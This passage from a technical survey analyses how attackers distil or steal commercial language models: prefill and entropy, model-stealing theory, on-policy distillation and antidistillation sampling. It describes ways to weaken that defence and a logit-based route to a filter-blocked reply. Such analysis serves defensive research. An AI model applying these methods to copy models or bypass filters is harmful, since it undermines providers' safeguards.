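The decline also limits how much variety an attacker can get by restarting a reply partway through. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment that branched new continuations from early and late points in a reasoning model's own replies. Majority votes were more accurate among the early branches than among the late ones, probably because continuations that share a long prefix also share its mistakes. Prefill lets an attacker branch anywhere, but late branches are likely to add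 less to a training set.

### Prefixes that lower entropy and prefixes that raise it

A few conventional words can lower a base model's entropy towards that of an aligned model. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each reply. Wherever its most probable token had a low probability, a much smaller aligned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied one word instead. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor then dropped, quickly on general instructions and more slowly on MMLU. The researchers think the base model already contains low-entropy continuations, and that a stock opening such as "Sure" leads the model into them.

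This supports the idea that a short prefix can have a lasting effect, but the procedure had advantages over prefill. The helper intervened exactly where the base model was uncertain and could do so again later in the reply, whereas a customer has to fix a prefill before the reply starts.

Unexpected text has the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a reply with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped where the random tokens ended, then generally fell as the model added text. This happened in both base and aligned models, but the aligned models had lower branching factors throughout, and theirs fell faster after the jump. The curve for Qwen3-4B-Instruct was less clear, because its branching factor ranged only from about 1.1 to 1.4 and sampling noise could distort it.

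Random text can also raise the branching factor when it appears in the prompt instead of the reply. In a related test, the prompt described a task, such as moving a fragile package through a warehouse, along with a plan and a message about what had happened next. The branching factor was higher after a message that upset the plan, or one made of random characters, than after a message that confirmed the plan. In the most heavily aligned models, the increase was small and sometimes close to zero.

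An attacker is more likely to prefill sensible text than random tokens. G. and Lindsey tested whether a model's entropy depends on which model wrote the text. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers to 20 questions, some written by the model itself and some by four other aligned models, and measured its entropy at each token. Entropy was lowest on the model's own answers. They repeated the comparison across five models of different families, and each had its lowest entropy on its own text. The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Fluent text from another model is therefore an imperfect substitute for the teacher's own text, especially when the teacher is large.

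Even a short, sensible prefix can raise entropy if it conflicts with what the model was about to write. G. and Lindsey gave models an open request, "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and prefilled the answer with "Haggis is". For comparison, they used the same prefix after a request to describe haggis. They did this for eight topics and measured average entropy over tokens 6 to 300. In the aligned model, entropy was higher after the open request for all eight topics. The base model showed the reverse pattern.

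A plausible reason is that aligned models settle on a topic before the first token. Over 50 replies to each open-ended request, the aligned model returned to the same few topics, while the base model varied much more. A prefix that forces a topic therefore disrupts a choice the aligned model has already made, whereas it only narrows the base model's options. The comparison changes the request and keeps the prefix, so it shows that a conflicting prefix leads to higher entropy than a fitting one, but not how either compares with no prefix.

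The nearest thing to a direct test of a one-token prefill comes from the same researchers. They took 20 chat prompts, appended a single token as the start of the reply, and recorded the entropy at the next position. They repeated this with tokens of 20 different ranks, from the most probable downwards. Let $S = -\log P(\text{token})$ be the surprise of the appended token, $H$ the entropy before it and $H'$ the entropy after it. The results roughly fit a straight line:

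$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx m\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope $m$ is positive, so the more surprising the token, the higher the entropy that follows. The A/B example shows the same pattern, since A has a surprise of 0.15 bits and is followed by an entropy of 0, while B has a surprise of 3.3 bits and is followed by an entropy of 2 bits. For the chat prompts, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token of average surprise. On web text without chat formatting, $\beta$ was near zero. The test compares one position with the next rather than prefilled replies with ordinary ones, so the fall it measures in chat includes some that would occur without prefill.

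### Where entropy lies in a reasoning trace

A distiller who wants reasoning traces cares about entropy over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it is spread very unevenly across them. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B answer problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and collected more than a million tokens. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672, about the entropy of a choice between two equally likely options. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) likewise reports that the lowest-entropy 60% of tokens add almost nothing to the total entropy.

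Entropy was high mostly at words that join steps or start new ones, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". It was very low at word endings, in pieces of code and inside mathematical expressions. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found similar transition words with a stricter test, which kept a passage only if most tokens in a five-token window were in the top 5% of their trace.

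Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy positions forks, and they tested this description by changing the temperature separately at the forks and at the other positions. Lowering it at the forks reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it worked far better at the forks than elsewhere, where a high temperature could produce nonsense. Most forks stayed the same after reinforcement learning. When they trained Qwen3-14B this way, 86.67% of the positions in its top fifth by entropy were also in the base model's top fifth.

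Later studies cast doubt on the link between high entropy and real choices. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most tokens used to plan the solution had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning. Many of the others reflected a choice between phrasings. *ARES* (2025) adds that punctuation and small function words often dominate single-token entropy, while "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even where the reasoning changes direction. High entropy can also mean that a model has had too little training on a task, and *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on how to distinguish this from a real choice.

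Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the choice of wording from the choice of substance. They divide the vocabulary into connectives and formatting on one side and content on the other. If $s$ is the total probability of the connectives and formatting, the entropy at a position splits exactly into

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_{\text{connective}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

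where $H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about which kind of token comes next. In their worked example, the boundary between two thoughts has higher total entropy than a point in the middle of a calculation. But its content entropy is only 0.08 nats, against 1.34 in the calculation. In models trained heavily on mathematics or on reasoning traces, connectives and formatting accounted for 26% to 41% of the top fifth of positions.

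This matters for a prefix such as "First", which fixes a connective and leaves the content to the model. Connectives carry some information about the content that follows, so fixing one can affect more than the uncertainty about the connective itself. In one distilled reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane measured 0.81 nats of mutual information between a connective and the next content token, so seeing the connective lowered uncertainty about that token by 0.81 nats on average. A particular connective can still raise that uncertainty, as B does in the two-token example.

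### What to expect from different prefixes

The experiments suggest different results for short and long prefixes, depending on how well the prefix fits what the model would have written.

| Prefix | Likely effect on later entropy in an aligned model | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| one word the model often starts with | small fall, mostly near the start | single tokens appended to chat prompts |
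| a few words on a topic the model would not have picked | rise | the "Haggis is" comparison |
| a long passage in the model's own style | low entropy from the first new token | decline along ordinary replies; lower entropy on a model's own text |
| a long passage unlike the model's writing | sharp rise where the prefix ends, then a decline | random tokens in place of the first 30 or 60 |

A long prefix in the model's own style gives an attacker a low-entropy start, but entropy is no lower than at the same position in an ordinary reply with the same text. Entropy may also depend on whether the reasoning in the prefix is sound. In *ERR+* (2026), entropy dropped after an exploratory phase in correct reasoning traces but stayed high in incorrect ones. If the same holds after prefill, a passage from a sound solution should lead to lower-entropy continuations than an equally fluent passage from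 a failed one. However, the study is correlational, and easy problems could produce both low entropy and correct answers.

The effect of a one-word prefix is the least certain. The word fixes one choice at the start of a trace that may contain dozens more, so it can have a large effect on later entropy only by changing what the model goes on to write. "First" might do this by committing the model to numbered steps, which would make the openings of later paragraphs easier to predict. Libon and colleagues found that "First" lowered the median entropy across all generated tokens, but they measured this under antidistillation sampling, which disturbs the opening that the prefix replaces.

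Memorised text is an exception to the last row of the table. Even when a passage from a training document looks nothing like the model's usual replies, the next words can be almost certain if the model has memorised the document.

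## What can be learned from samples, chosen prefixes and logits

Choosing a prefix also lets an attacker learn things about a model that are very hard to learn from ordinary replies. Learning theorists study this by treating the model as an unknown probability distribution over token sequences and giving a learner one of three kinds of access to it.

| Access | What the learner sends | What the learner receives | Nearest API equivalent |
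|---|---|---|---|
| independent samples | nothing | a fresh random sequence | repeated calls with one fixed prompt |
| conditional queries | any prefix | a random continuation of that prefix | prefill with text output |
| logit queries | any prefix | the log-probability of every possible next token | prefill with complete logprobs |

The learner succeeds if it can then generate sequences from nearly the same distribution. The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and the copy give to any event. A learner is efficient if its number of queries and computing time grow polynomially with the length of the sequences. Doubling the length then multiplies both by at most a fixed factor, such as 8, whereas exponential growth would square them.

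### The noisy-parity example

Suppose a source emits 100 random bits and then one more. The last bit is the parity of a secret subset of the first 100 (1 if the subset contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise), except that the source randomly flips it with probability 1/10. A learner who finds the subset can reproduce the source exactly.

Samples contain enough information to identify the subset. There are $2^{100}$ possible subsets, and each sample provides about 0.53 bits of information about which one is correct, so roughly 190 samples would suffice for a learner with unlimited computing time. If the source made no errors, the computation would also be easy, because each sample would be a linear equation and slightly more than 100 of them would determine the subset. With errors, a tenth of the equations are false, and nothing in the samples marks which ones. Unless the subset is small,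 statistics on small groups of bits don't help, because any few bits of the output look like independent coin tosses.

Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm solves this problem from samples. This belief concerns how running time grows with the number of bits, and a laptop can still solve the problem for 100 bits with 10% noise. A batch of 100 samples is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries, so the laptop can solve one batch after another until a solution fits the remaining data. At 1,000 bits, a batch of 1,000 samples is free of errors about once in $10^{46}$ tries.

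Conditional queries make the problem easy. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, describe the method: the learner submits a prefix of 100 bits in which a single bit is 1, and looks at the last bit that comes back. If the chosen position belongs to the subset, the answer is 1 nine times out of ten. Otherwise it is 0 nine times out of ten. The learner repeats the query 25 times and takes the majority answer, which is wrong with probability

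$$\sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{25-k} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

Testing all 100 positions takes 2,500 queries, and the chance of even one mistake is under 2 in 100,000. For 1,000 bits, the same procedure takes 25,000 queries.

The learner gains because it can repeat the same prefix 25 times and compare prefixes that differ in one position. In ordinary samples, any particular 100-bit prefix appears about once in $10^{30}$ sequences. The gain does not come from lower entropy, because the last bit has an entropy of 0.47 bits after every full prefix, whether the learner chose the prefix or the source produced it.

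### The cost of waiting for a prefix

The cost of the substitute for prefill, discarding replies until one begins with the wanted prefix, is easy to calculate. Let $p = P(a \mid x)$ be the probability that a reply to prompt $x$ begins with $a$, and let $N$ be the number of calls until one does. The first call succeeds with probability $p$, and otherwise the learner has used one call and is back where it started, so

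$$E[N] = 1 + (1-p)\,E[N] \quad\Rightarrow\quad E[N] = \frac{1}{P(a \mid x)}$$

Without prefill, a learner needs 20 calls on average to sample a single token of probability 0.05. All 20 calls fail 36% of the time, and the learner needs 59 calls to be 95% sure of at least one success. For a 50-token prefix whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 each, the average is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$ calls. Collecting several continuations multiplies the number of calls again, whereas with prefill each continuation takes one call.

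The number of calls needed to obtain a typical opening again depends on the opening's entropy, which is the average of $-\log P(a \mid x)$ over the openings that the model writes. For a $k$-token opening from a model with branching factor $B$, it typically takes about $B^k$ calls. Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 1.2 near the start of some aligned models' replies, at which 50 tokens take about 9,000 calls. At a factor of 2, they take about $10^{15}$. A black-box attacker can therefore imitate prefill with relatively few calls for short openings that the model is likely to write, but not for a long passage that someone else wrote. A defence that makes the wanted opening rarer increases the number of calls accordingly.

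### Estimating probabilities from text

An attacker with prefill but no logprobs can still estimate next-token probabilities by sending the same prefix $n$ times and counting the tokens that come back. If a token has true probability $p$, its observed share has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Repeated sampling quickly shows which tokens a model favours, but measuring the probabilities of the others takes many more draws. With 1,000 draws, the estimate for a token of probability 0.3 has a standard error of 0.014. For a token of probability 0.001, the standard error is 0.001, as large as the probability itself, and reducing it to 10% of the probability takes about 100,000 draws.

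The same method gives the probability of a whole passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. For the earlier 50-token passage, an attacker can supply each of its beginnings in turn and draw 5,000 next tokens after each. This takes 250,000 calls, and the errors in the 50 estimates combine to about 10%. An attacker relying on samples would need about $10^{15}$ calls to see the passage once. The saving shrinks when the passage contains rare tokens. Kakade and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the number of draws grows with the square of the passage's length and with the inverse square of its least likely token's probability.

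### Hidden Markov models and rank

Noisy parity has a special structure that makes it easy to query. Proving that conditional queries help more generally requires a wider class of distributions, and the classic choice is the hidden Markov model, a machine with a limited number of internal states. At each step it emits a token with probabilities that depend only on its current state, then moves at random to another state. An observer sees only the tokens, not the states.

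The parity source is such a machine. Its state needs to record only the position in the sequence, the bit it is about to emit and the running parity of the secret bits.

The theorists use that last property. They consider a table with a column for every possible prefix of a given length, a row for every possible continuation, and in each cell the probability of that continuation after that prefix. The table is far too large to write down, but a prefix can affect the future only by changing the probability that the machine is in each state, so with $S$ states every column is a weighted average of the same $S$ columns. Such a table has rank at most $S$, and a distribution has rank $S$ if that holds for prefixes of every length. In the parity example, each prefix length has only two different columns, one for even parity so far and one for odd.

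Kakade and colleagues proved that a learner that can request the exact probability of any continuation can efficiently learn any low-rank distribution over binary sequences. They also proved that a learner that receives only random continuations can do so if the distribution has high fidelity. Fidelity is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of a suitably weighted version of the table. It is small when some prefixes have such similar distributions over continuations that a reasonable number of samples can't distinguish them. Noisy parity with a 10% error rate has high fidelity (at least 0.32). Some other hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity, and Kakade and colleagues left open whether these can be learned efficiently from random continuations alone.

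Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, gave an algorithm that learns any rank-$S$ distribution from conditional queries. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in $S$, the number of possible tokens, the sequence length and the inverse of the permitted error. The learner can then generate any number of sequences without querying the original model again.

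Their algorithm first finds, for each position, at most $S$ reference prefixes whose futures can be combined to approximate the future of almost any other prefix. To generate text, it represents the current text as a combination of these prefixes and computes the next-token probabilities from that combination. After drawing a token, it converts the combination into one over the reference prefixes for the next position. Each conversion introduces a small error, and with the obvious methods the error can double every time, growing by a factor of about $10^{30}$ over 100 tokens.

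Liu and Moitra prevent this by replacing the combination, after each token, with the nearest one whose coefficients stay within fixed limits. They measure nearness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference in log-probability between two distributions. If the truth is among the permitted combinations, this replacement never moves the estimate further from it, so errors add up along the sequence instead of multiplying.

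### From probabilities to logits

Real language models do not have low rank in this sense. If someone samples a few different prefixes from a model, the long continuations plausible after one are almost impossible after another, so the table's columns barely overlap and none is a combination of the others. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found much more structure after taking logarithms. They built tables of logits for many open models, and low-rank tables approximated all of them well. This structure was absent at the start of training and appeared early in pretraining.

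In one experiment with OLMo-1b, researchers approximated a prompt's row of logits as a combination of the rows for unrelated, even nonsensical, prompts. They then generated a coherent reply to the original prompt while querying the model only on the unrelated ones. An attacker may therefore be able to recover much of the model's response to a prompt that a filter blocks. The attacker would need access to logits and would have to append the reply generated so far to each unrelated prompt.

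A model with low logit rank can still be hard to learn from samples, as noisy parity, which has a logit rank of only 2, shows. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) therefore assumed that the learner can query logits, and proved that it can then efficiently copy any model whose logits are close enough, on average, to a low-rank table. A simplified version of their algorithm, run on a tiny model trained on children's stories, produced readable but odd sentences.

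The theorem gives a useful guarantee only if the rank-$d$ approximation has an average error below about $d^{-9.5}$, ignoring further factors for length and vocabulary. The researchers measured the error on OLMo2-1b with 4,000 prefixes and 4,000 continuations, for ranks from 5 to 500, and found that it fell roughly as $d^{-0.1}$. At that rate, halving the error requires about a thousandfold increase in rank. At rank 100, the theorem requires an error below $10^{-19}$, but the measured trend implies a drop of only about a third from rank 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the model they measured, although a better proof might narrow the gap.

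The bound on the number of queries is also far from practical. It contains the thirteenth power of the sequence length and the fourth power of the vocabulary size. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, these two factors alone come to $10^{46}$. The fact that the bound is polynomial therefore doesn't show that the attack is practical, although an actual attack might need far fewer queries than this proven upper limit.

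It is an open question whether conditional queries could replace logit queries in this result. The obstacle is that the algorithm uses the logits of rare tokens, which almost never appear in random draws. If every logit lies within $\lambda$ of the average, estimating the logits from draws multiplies the number of queries needed by about $e^{2\lambda}$, which is 7 for $\lambda = 1$ and 500 million for $\lambda = 10$. Golowich and colleagues note that a high temperature shrinks the logits and makes this factor manageable. An attacker would need an API that permits such temperatures, and Anthropic's API does not permit them for its recent Opus models.

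In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) knew of no production API that returned complete logits after a chosen prefix, so they worked from partial logprobs and a setting that let customers raise or lower chosen logits. For under $20, they recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation that cannot be determined from outputs. They needed no prefill, because the last layer affects the logits after any prompt. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

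### How far the theory applies to a chat API

In the theoretical papers, a sequence isn't divided into prompt and reply, and a learner either can choose the prefix or can't. A chat customer always chooses the prompt, so even black-box access allows conditional queries whose prefix ends where the model's reply begins. Removing prefill only rules out prefixes that extend into the reply.

The large theoretical gap between samples and conditional queries carries over to black-box and prefill access only where the informative context is text that the model normally writes. In the parity example, suppose a model reads 100 bits in the user's message and answers with the noisy parity of a hidden subset of them. The attacker can set each bit in the prompt and find the subset with 2,500 black-box calls. The same attack requires prefill if the model writes the 100 random bits itself at the start of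 its reply and then adds the parity.

To see how the teacher would continue a reasoning trace, such as a half-finished derivation with a particular mistake in it, an attacker needs to place the trace at the start of the teacher's reply. Pasting it into the user's message changes the context, as does asking the teacher to begin its reply with it.

The hardness results also describe the worst case, showing that some distributions are infeasible to learn from samples. Ordinary text is evidently not one of them, since developers pretrain language models on text without being able to query its source. Distillation from sampled replies also works, as in Jiang's experiment with two Qwen models, and it does not require matching the teacher's probabilities over all sequences. The theory therefore shows that prefix control can help enormously, but not how much it helps against a particular commercial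 model.

### Teachers that continue a student's answer

Chosen prefixes have a more practical use in addressing a weakness of ordinary distillation. The student trains on text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) describes this mismatch, known as exposure bias. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply and the teacher provides guidance throughout, so the student learns from the situations it gets into.

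In the standard form, training brings the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's at every position in the student's reply. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that this requires the teacher's full next-token distribution and a shared tokenizer, and that the strongest commercial models usually provide neither.

*Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the logits with text. The student completes a whole attempt, which the method divides into steps. For each step, the teacher receives the original task and the student's earlier steps and writes its own version of the next one. The student then trains on these versions. The teacher's text never enters the attempt, so every correction starts from a point the student reached on its own.

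Sun and colleagues tested this method on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. On 134 tasks in unfamiliar settings, the student completed 82.09%, compared with 60.45% for on-policy distillation with logits and 25.37% for ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. The teacher completed 76.87%. On a harder set, the new method's success rate was 10.74%, no better than distillation with logits. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper with the same set-up, so small differences in training may account for some of the gap. In mathematics, Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 10 percentage points over distillation with logits.

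They describe the method as suitable for black-box teachers because it uses only generated text. Whether it needs prefill depends on the task. In ALFWorld, each step is a complete turn, so the student's earlier actions can go into the conversation history as finished assistant messages. In mathematics, the steps are paragraphs of a single answer, so the teacher has to continue an unfinished reply. On an API without prefill, the attacker would have to move that partial answer into the prompt.

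Shorter steps bring the method closer to distillation with logits. If each step is one token, the teacher draws a token $y$ from its own distribution $q$ after the student's prefix, and the student, with distribution $\pi$, trains to predict it. The expected loss is

$$E_{y \sim q}[-\log \pi(y)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The teacher's entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the student, so reducing this loss reduces the KL divergence between them. An attacker with prefill and text output could in principle train towards the teacher's full distribution without seeing any logits, at one call per token. Higher entropy makes each draw a noisier estimate of that distribution. Longer steps need fewer calls, and Sun and colleagues find that the teacher generates about as much text per example as in ordinary fine-tuning. The method uses more calls $Q$ on the same prompts $D$, and each call resends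 the student's answer so far, which adds to the bill on an API that charges for input.

In other experiments, the teacher continues for longer. In one method from *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), the student acts for a random number of turns, from 0 to 40, and then the teacher completes the task. DAgger is an older technique from robotics in which an expert labels the situations a learner reaches. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that training on the teacher's probabilities after student-written prefixes solves the same problem as DAgger, provided the training set keeps the data from earlier rounds.

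| Method | What the teacher contributes | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| token-level on-policy distillation | probabilities at every token of the student's reply | logits after prefixes inside the reply |
| step-level, mathematics | the next paragraph of the student's unfinished answer | text and prefill |
| step-level, agent tasks | the next turn after the student's earlier turns | text and an editable conversation history |
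| completion of a student's task | all remaining turns | text and an editable conversation history |
| adversarial or rubric-based training | its own answers to the prompts | text only |

Anthropic's October 2026 limits on editing the history are therefore more relevant to the agent methods than its removal of prefill.

*Meet Students Where They Are* reports that a teacher's strong performance does not guarantee useful guidance when it continues a prefix that a student wrote. The paper's solution is to train the teacher on such prefixes first, which an outsider can't do to a commercial model. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) criticizes DAgger for relying on the teacher at every step, although many actions prove right or wrong only later. Its method corrects the student's first error, lets the student continue, and filters out corrections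 that fail. These problems are consistent with the finding by G. and Lindsey that a model is less certain when continuing another model's text than its own.

On-policy learning is also possible without control over the teacher's reply. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a second model, a discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student for answers that the discriminator mistakes for the teacher's. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise uses only the teacher's text to judge the student's attempts. In both cases, the attacker collects ordinary replies and does the rest locally. Unlike these methods, prefill allows a direct correction at the point where the student went wrong. None of these comparisons isolates the value of prefill, because the training method changes along with the access.

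## Antidistillation sampling and its dependence on entropy

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) is a defence for a provider that wants customers to read a model's reasoning traces but doesn't want anyone to train on them. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) argued in *Antidistillation Sampling* that the threat of distillation pushes providers to hide traces and token probabilities, and proposed altering the traces instead. The provider shifts the teacher's next-token probabilities so that tokens likely to harm a student come up more often. The shift has to be small enough that the teacher still solves customers' problems.

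### How ADS scores each token

The provider doesn't know which student an attacker will train, so it uses a stand-in called the proxy student, with parameters $\theta_P$. It also chooses a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly the proxy performs at the skill the provider wants to protect. Savani and colleagues used the supervised fine-tuning loss (negative log-likelihood) on a fixed set of texts.

Suppose the proxy trained on a single token $v$ from the teacher. One step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, would move its parameters to $\theta_P + \eta \nabla \log p_P(v)$, where $p_P(v)$ is the probability that the proxy gives to $v$ after the text so far. The harm done by $v$ is the resulting change in the loss:

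$$\ell\big(\theta_P + \eta \nabla \log p_P(v)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

If this is positive, training on $v$ makes the proxy worse at the protected skill. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the provider would need 100,000 gradients and 100,000 loss evaluations to compute it directly for each token of every reply.

There is a shortcut. When the step is small, the change in the loss is close to $\eta$ times an inner product:

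$$\langle g,\ \nabla \log p_P(v) \rangle, \qquad g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$$

Here $g$ is the loss gradient, the direction in which the proxy gets worse fastest. The inner product is the rate at which the loss rises as training makes $v$ more likely. It is also the rate at which $\log p_P(v)$ rises as the parameters move along $g$, and this second rate is cheap to estimate for all tokens at once. The provider keeps a second copy of the proxy, moved a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$, and compares the two:

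$$\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p_{\theta_P + \epsilon g}(v) - \log p_{\theta_P}(v)}{\epsilon}$$

A token gets a high score if the worsened copy gives it more probability than the original does. The full procedure is then:

1. Before serving any customer, the provider computes $g$ once and stores both copies of the proxy.
2. For each new token, it runs the teacher and both copies on the text so far. Two passes through the proxy give $\Delta$ for the whole vocabulary.
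3. It draws the token from the adjusted distribution

$$\tilde p(v) \propto \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau} \log p(v) + \lambda \Delta(v)\right)$$

where $p$ is the teacher's own distribution, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

The distance $\epsilon$ must be large enough that rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic don't swamp the difference, but small enough that the straight-line approximation holds. Savani and colleagues checked the estimate against the exact derivative on GPT2-Large, an older and smaller model, and chose $10^{-4}$ by trial for their main experiments. Libon and colleagues give a variant that compares copies moved by $\epsilon$ in opposite directions, which also takes two passes and is usually more accurate.

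The added compute depends on the proxy's size relative to the teacher's, because the compute for a pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Two passes through a proxy with 3 billion parameters nearly double the compute needed to run a teacher with 7 billion, but they would add about 1% for a teacher with 700 billion.

The score is a local estimate that describes one small update from the proxy's starting point. A real student makes many updates on whole traces and may have a different architecture, so whether the scores carry over to it must be tested experimentally.

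### The strength setting and the original results

At $\lambda = 0$, ADS is ordinary temperature sampling. As $\lambda$ rises, the traces become worse training data, but the teacher also makes more mistakes, so stronger protection lowers the quality of the provider's own product.

In the original experiments, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Savani and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's traces for four epochs with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They tested the teacher and the student on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark.

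Any method that scrambles the output will make it less useful for training, so ADS should be compared with a cruder method that lowers the teacher's accuracy by the same amount. Savani and colleagues used sampling at higher temperatures. When the two methods left the teacher equally accurate, students trained on ADS traces did much worse on both benchmarks than students trained on the high-temperature traces. Raising the temperature brought the student below its pre-distillation accuracy only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%, whereas with ADS the teacher still scored 70% when the student fell below that level. In a further control, the researchers shuffled the scores among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, which keeps the size of the disturbance but destroys the information about which tokens do harm.

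Libon and colleagues obtained a similar result on GSM8K when they repeated the experiment. The student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by about 20%.

These results were a 2025 proof of concept that used small models and covered only mathematics. The proxy and the student came from different families, so the scores transferred from one architecture to another, but this was shown for only one pair. The attacker was also as naive as Jiang's. Libon and colleagues have since weakened ADS by cleaning the traces, making more queries and using prefill.

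Teacher accuracy is a better scale than $\lambda$ for comparing experiments, because values of $\lambda$ mean little outside their own set-up. One of the original example traces comes from a setting with $\lambda = 0.0036$ and a teacher accuracy of 71%, while Libon and colleagues reached 70% at $\lambda = 0.107$.

### When a rival token overtakes the top one

Let $a$ be the teacher's most probable token at some position and $b$ any other token, with probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$. ADS makes $b$ more likely than $a$ when $b$ has the larger adjusted score:

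$$\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_b + \lambda \Delta_b > \tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_a + \lambda \Delta_a$$

The constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 is the same for both tokens, so it drops out. Rearranging gives the condition for an argmax flip:

$$\lambda(\Delta_b - \Delta_a) > \tfrac{1}{\tau} \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

The left side is the push that ADS gives to $b$ relative to $a$, and the right side is the gap that the push must exceed. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and the push is 1.0. If $a$ and $b$ have probabilities 0.30 and 0.20, the gap is $\log 1.5 = 0.41$, and $b$ becomes more likely than $a$. If they have probabilities 0.95 and 0.02, the gap is $\log 47.5 = 3.86$, and $a$ remains more likely.

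The condition depends on the gap between the leading tokens, and entropy does not appear in it. Entropy is a proxy for the gap because when probability is spread widely, other tokens are usually close to the top one. The last two rows of this table show how entropy can fail to track the gap.

| Top token | Best rival | Other tokens | Entropy (nats) | Push needed | Does a push of 1.0 flip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
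| 0.30 | 0.20 | five at 0.10 | 1.83 | 0.41 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | three at 0.01 | 0.27 | 3.86 | no |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | one at 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.001 | 399 at 0.001 | 3.07 | 6.40 | no |

The third distribution has less than a quarter of the entropy of the fourth, yet the slightest perturbation changes its most likely token. The fourth has the highest entropy in the table and the largest gap.

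Low entropy guarantees that a small enough push won't change the top token. With a push of 1.0 at temperature 1, a rival token can overtake only if it has more than $1/e$, or 37%, of the top token's probability. The top token must then hold less than 73%, which means the entropy is at least 0.58 nats. A push of 1.0 therefore never changes the top token when entropy is below that level. At higher entropy, the outcome depends on the gap between the two tokens. Much of a typical reasoning trace falls below the threshold. Just over half the tokens that Wang and colleagues measured had an entropy below 0.01, where a rival would need a push of more than 6.6 to overtake.

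The proxy works reasonably well in practice. Libon and colleagues found that ADS changed the teacher's top token at a larger share of positions as the teacher's entropy rose.

A push can change the reply without causing a flip, because the software samples and doesn't always take the top token. A push of 1.0 multiplies the odds of $b$ against $a$ by $e$, or about 2.7, whether or not the order changes. If only $b$'s score changes, its probability rises from 20% to 40% in the first row of the table and from 2% to 5% in the second. Even in the fourth row, if half of the 400 rivals get a push of +1.0 and the other half −1.0, the top token's probability drops from 60% to 49% without a flip. High entropy is a better warning of this damage than a count of flips, which misses it.

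The condition also depends on temperature. Lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.25 multiplies every gap by four, so the pair at 0.30 and 0.20 would need a push of 1.62. ADS adds $\lambda\Delta$ after dividing by $\tau$, so a customer who can lower the temperature weakens the defence unless the provider raises $\lambda$ to match. Libon and colleagues did not test this.

### Stray tokens and long repetitions

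ADS visibly damages traces. Libon and colleagues describe two kinds of damage: irrelevant tokens at the start of a trace and between paragraphs, and long runs of repeated nonsense.

One example is a trace for a problem about a tennis player who faces 175 balls and misses some. The trace opens with the fragment "kits" attached to the player's name, and several later lines begin with "kit" or "lark". The arithmetic between these fragments is clean and leads to the right answer, 110. The trace then continues with a passage about a warm winter in Wisconsin and repeats the Chinese words for "cricket bat" over and over.

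The flip condition explains where the fragments appear. Many words can begin a paragraph, so the gap between the leading candidates is small and a modest push changes which one is chosen. Halfway through "40 + 25 = 65", the next token is almost certain, so the same push is unlikely to change it.

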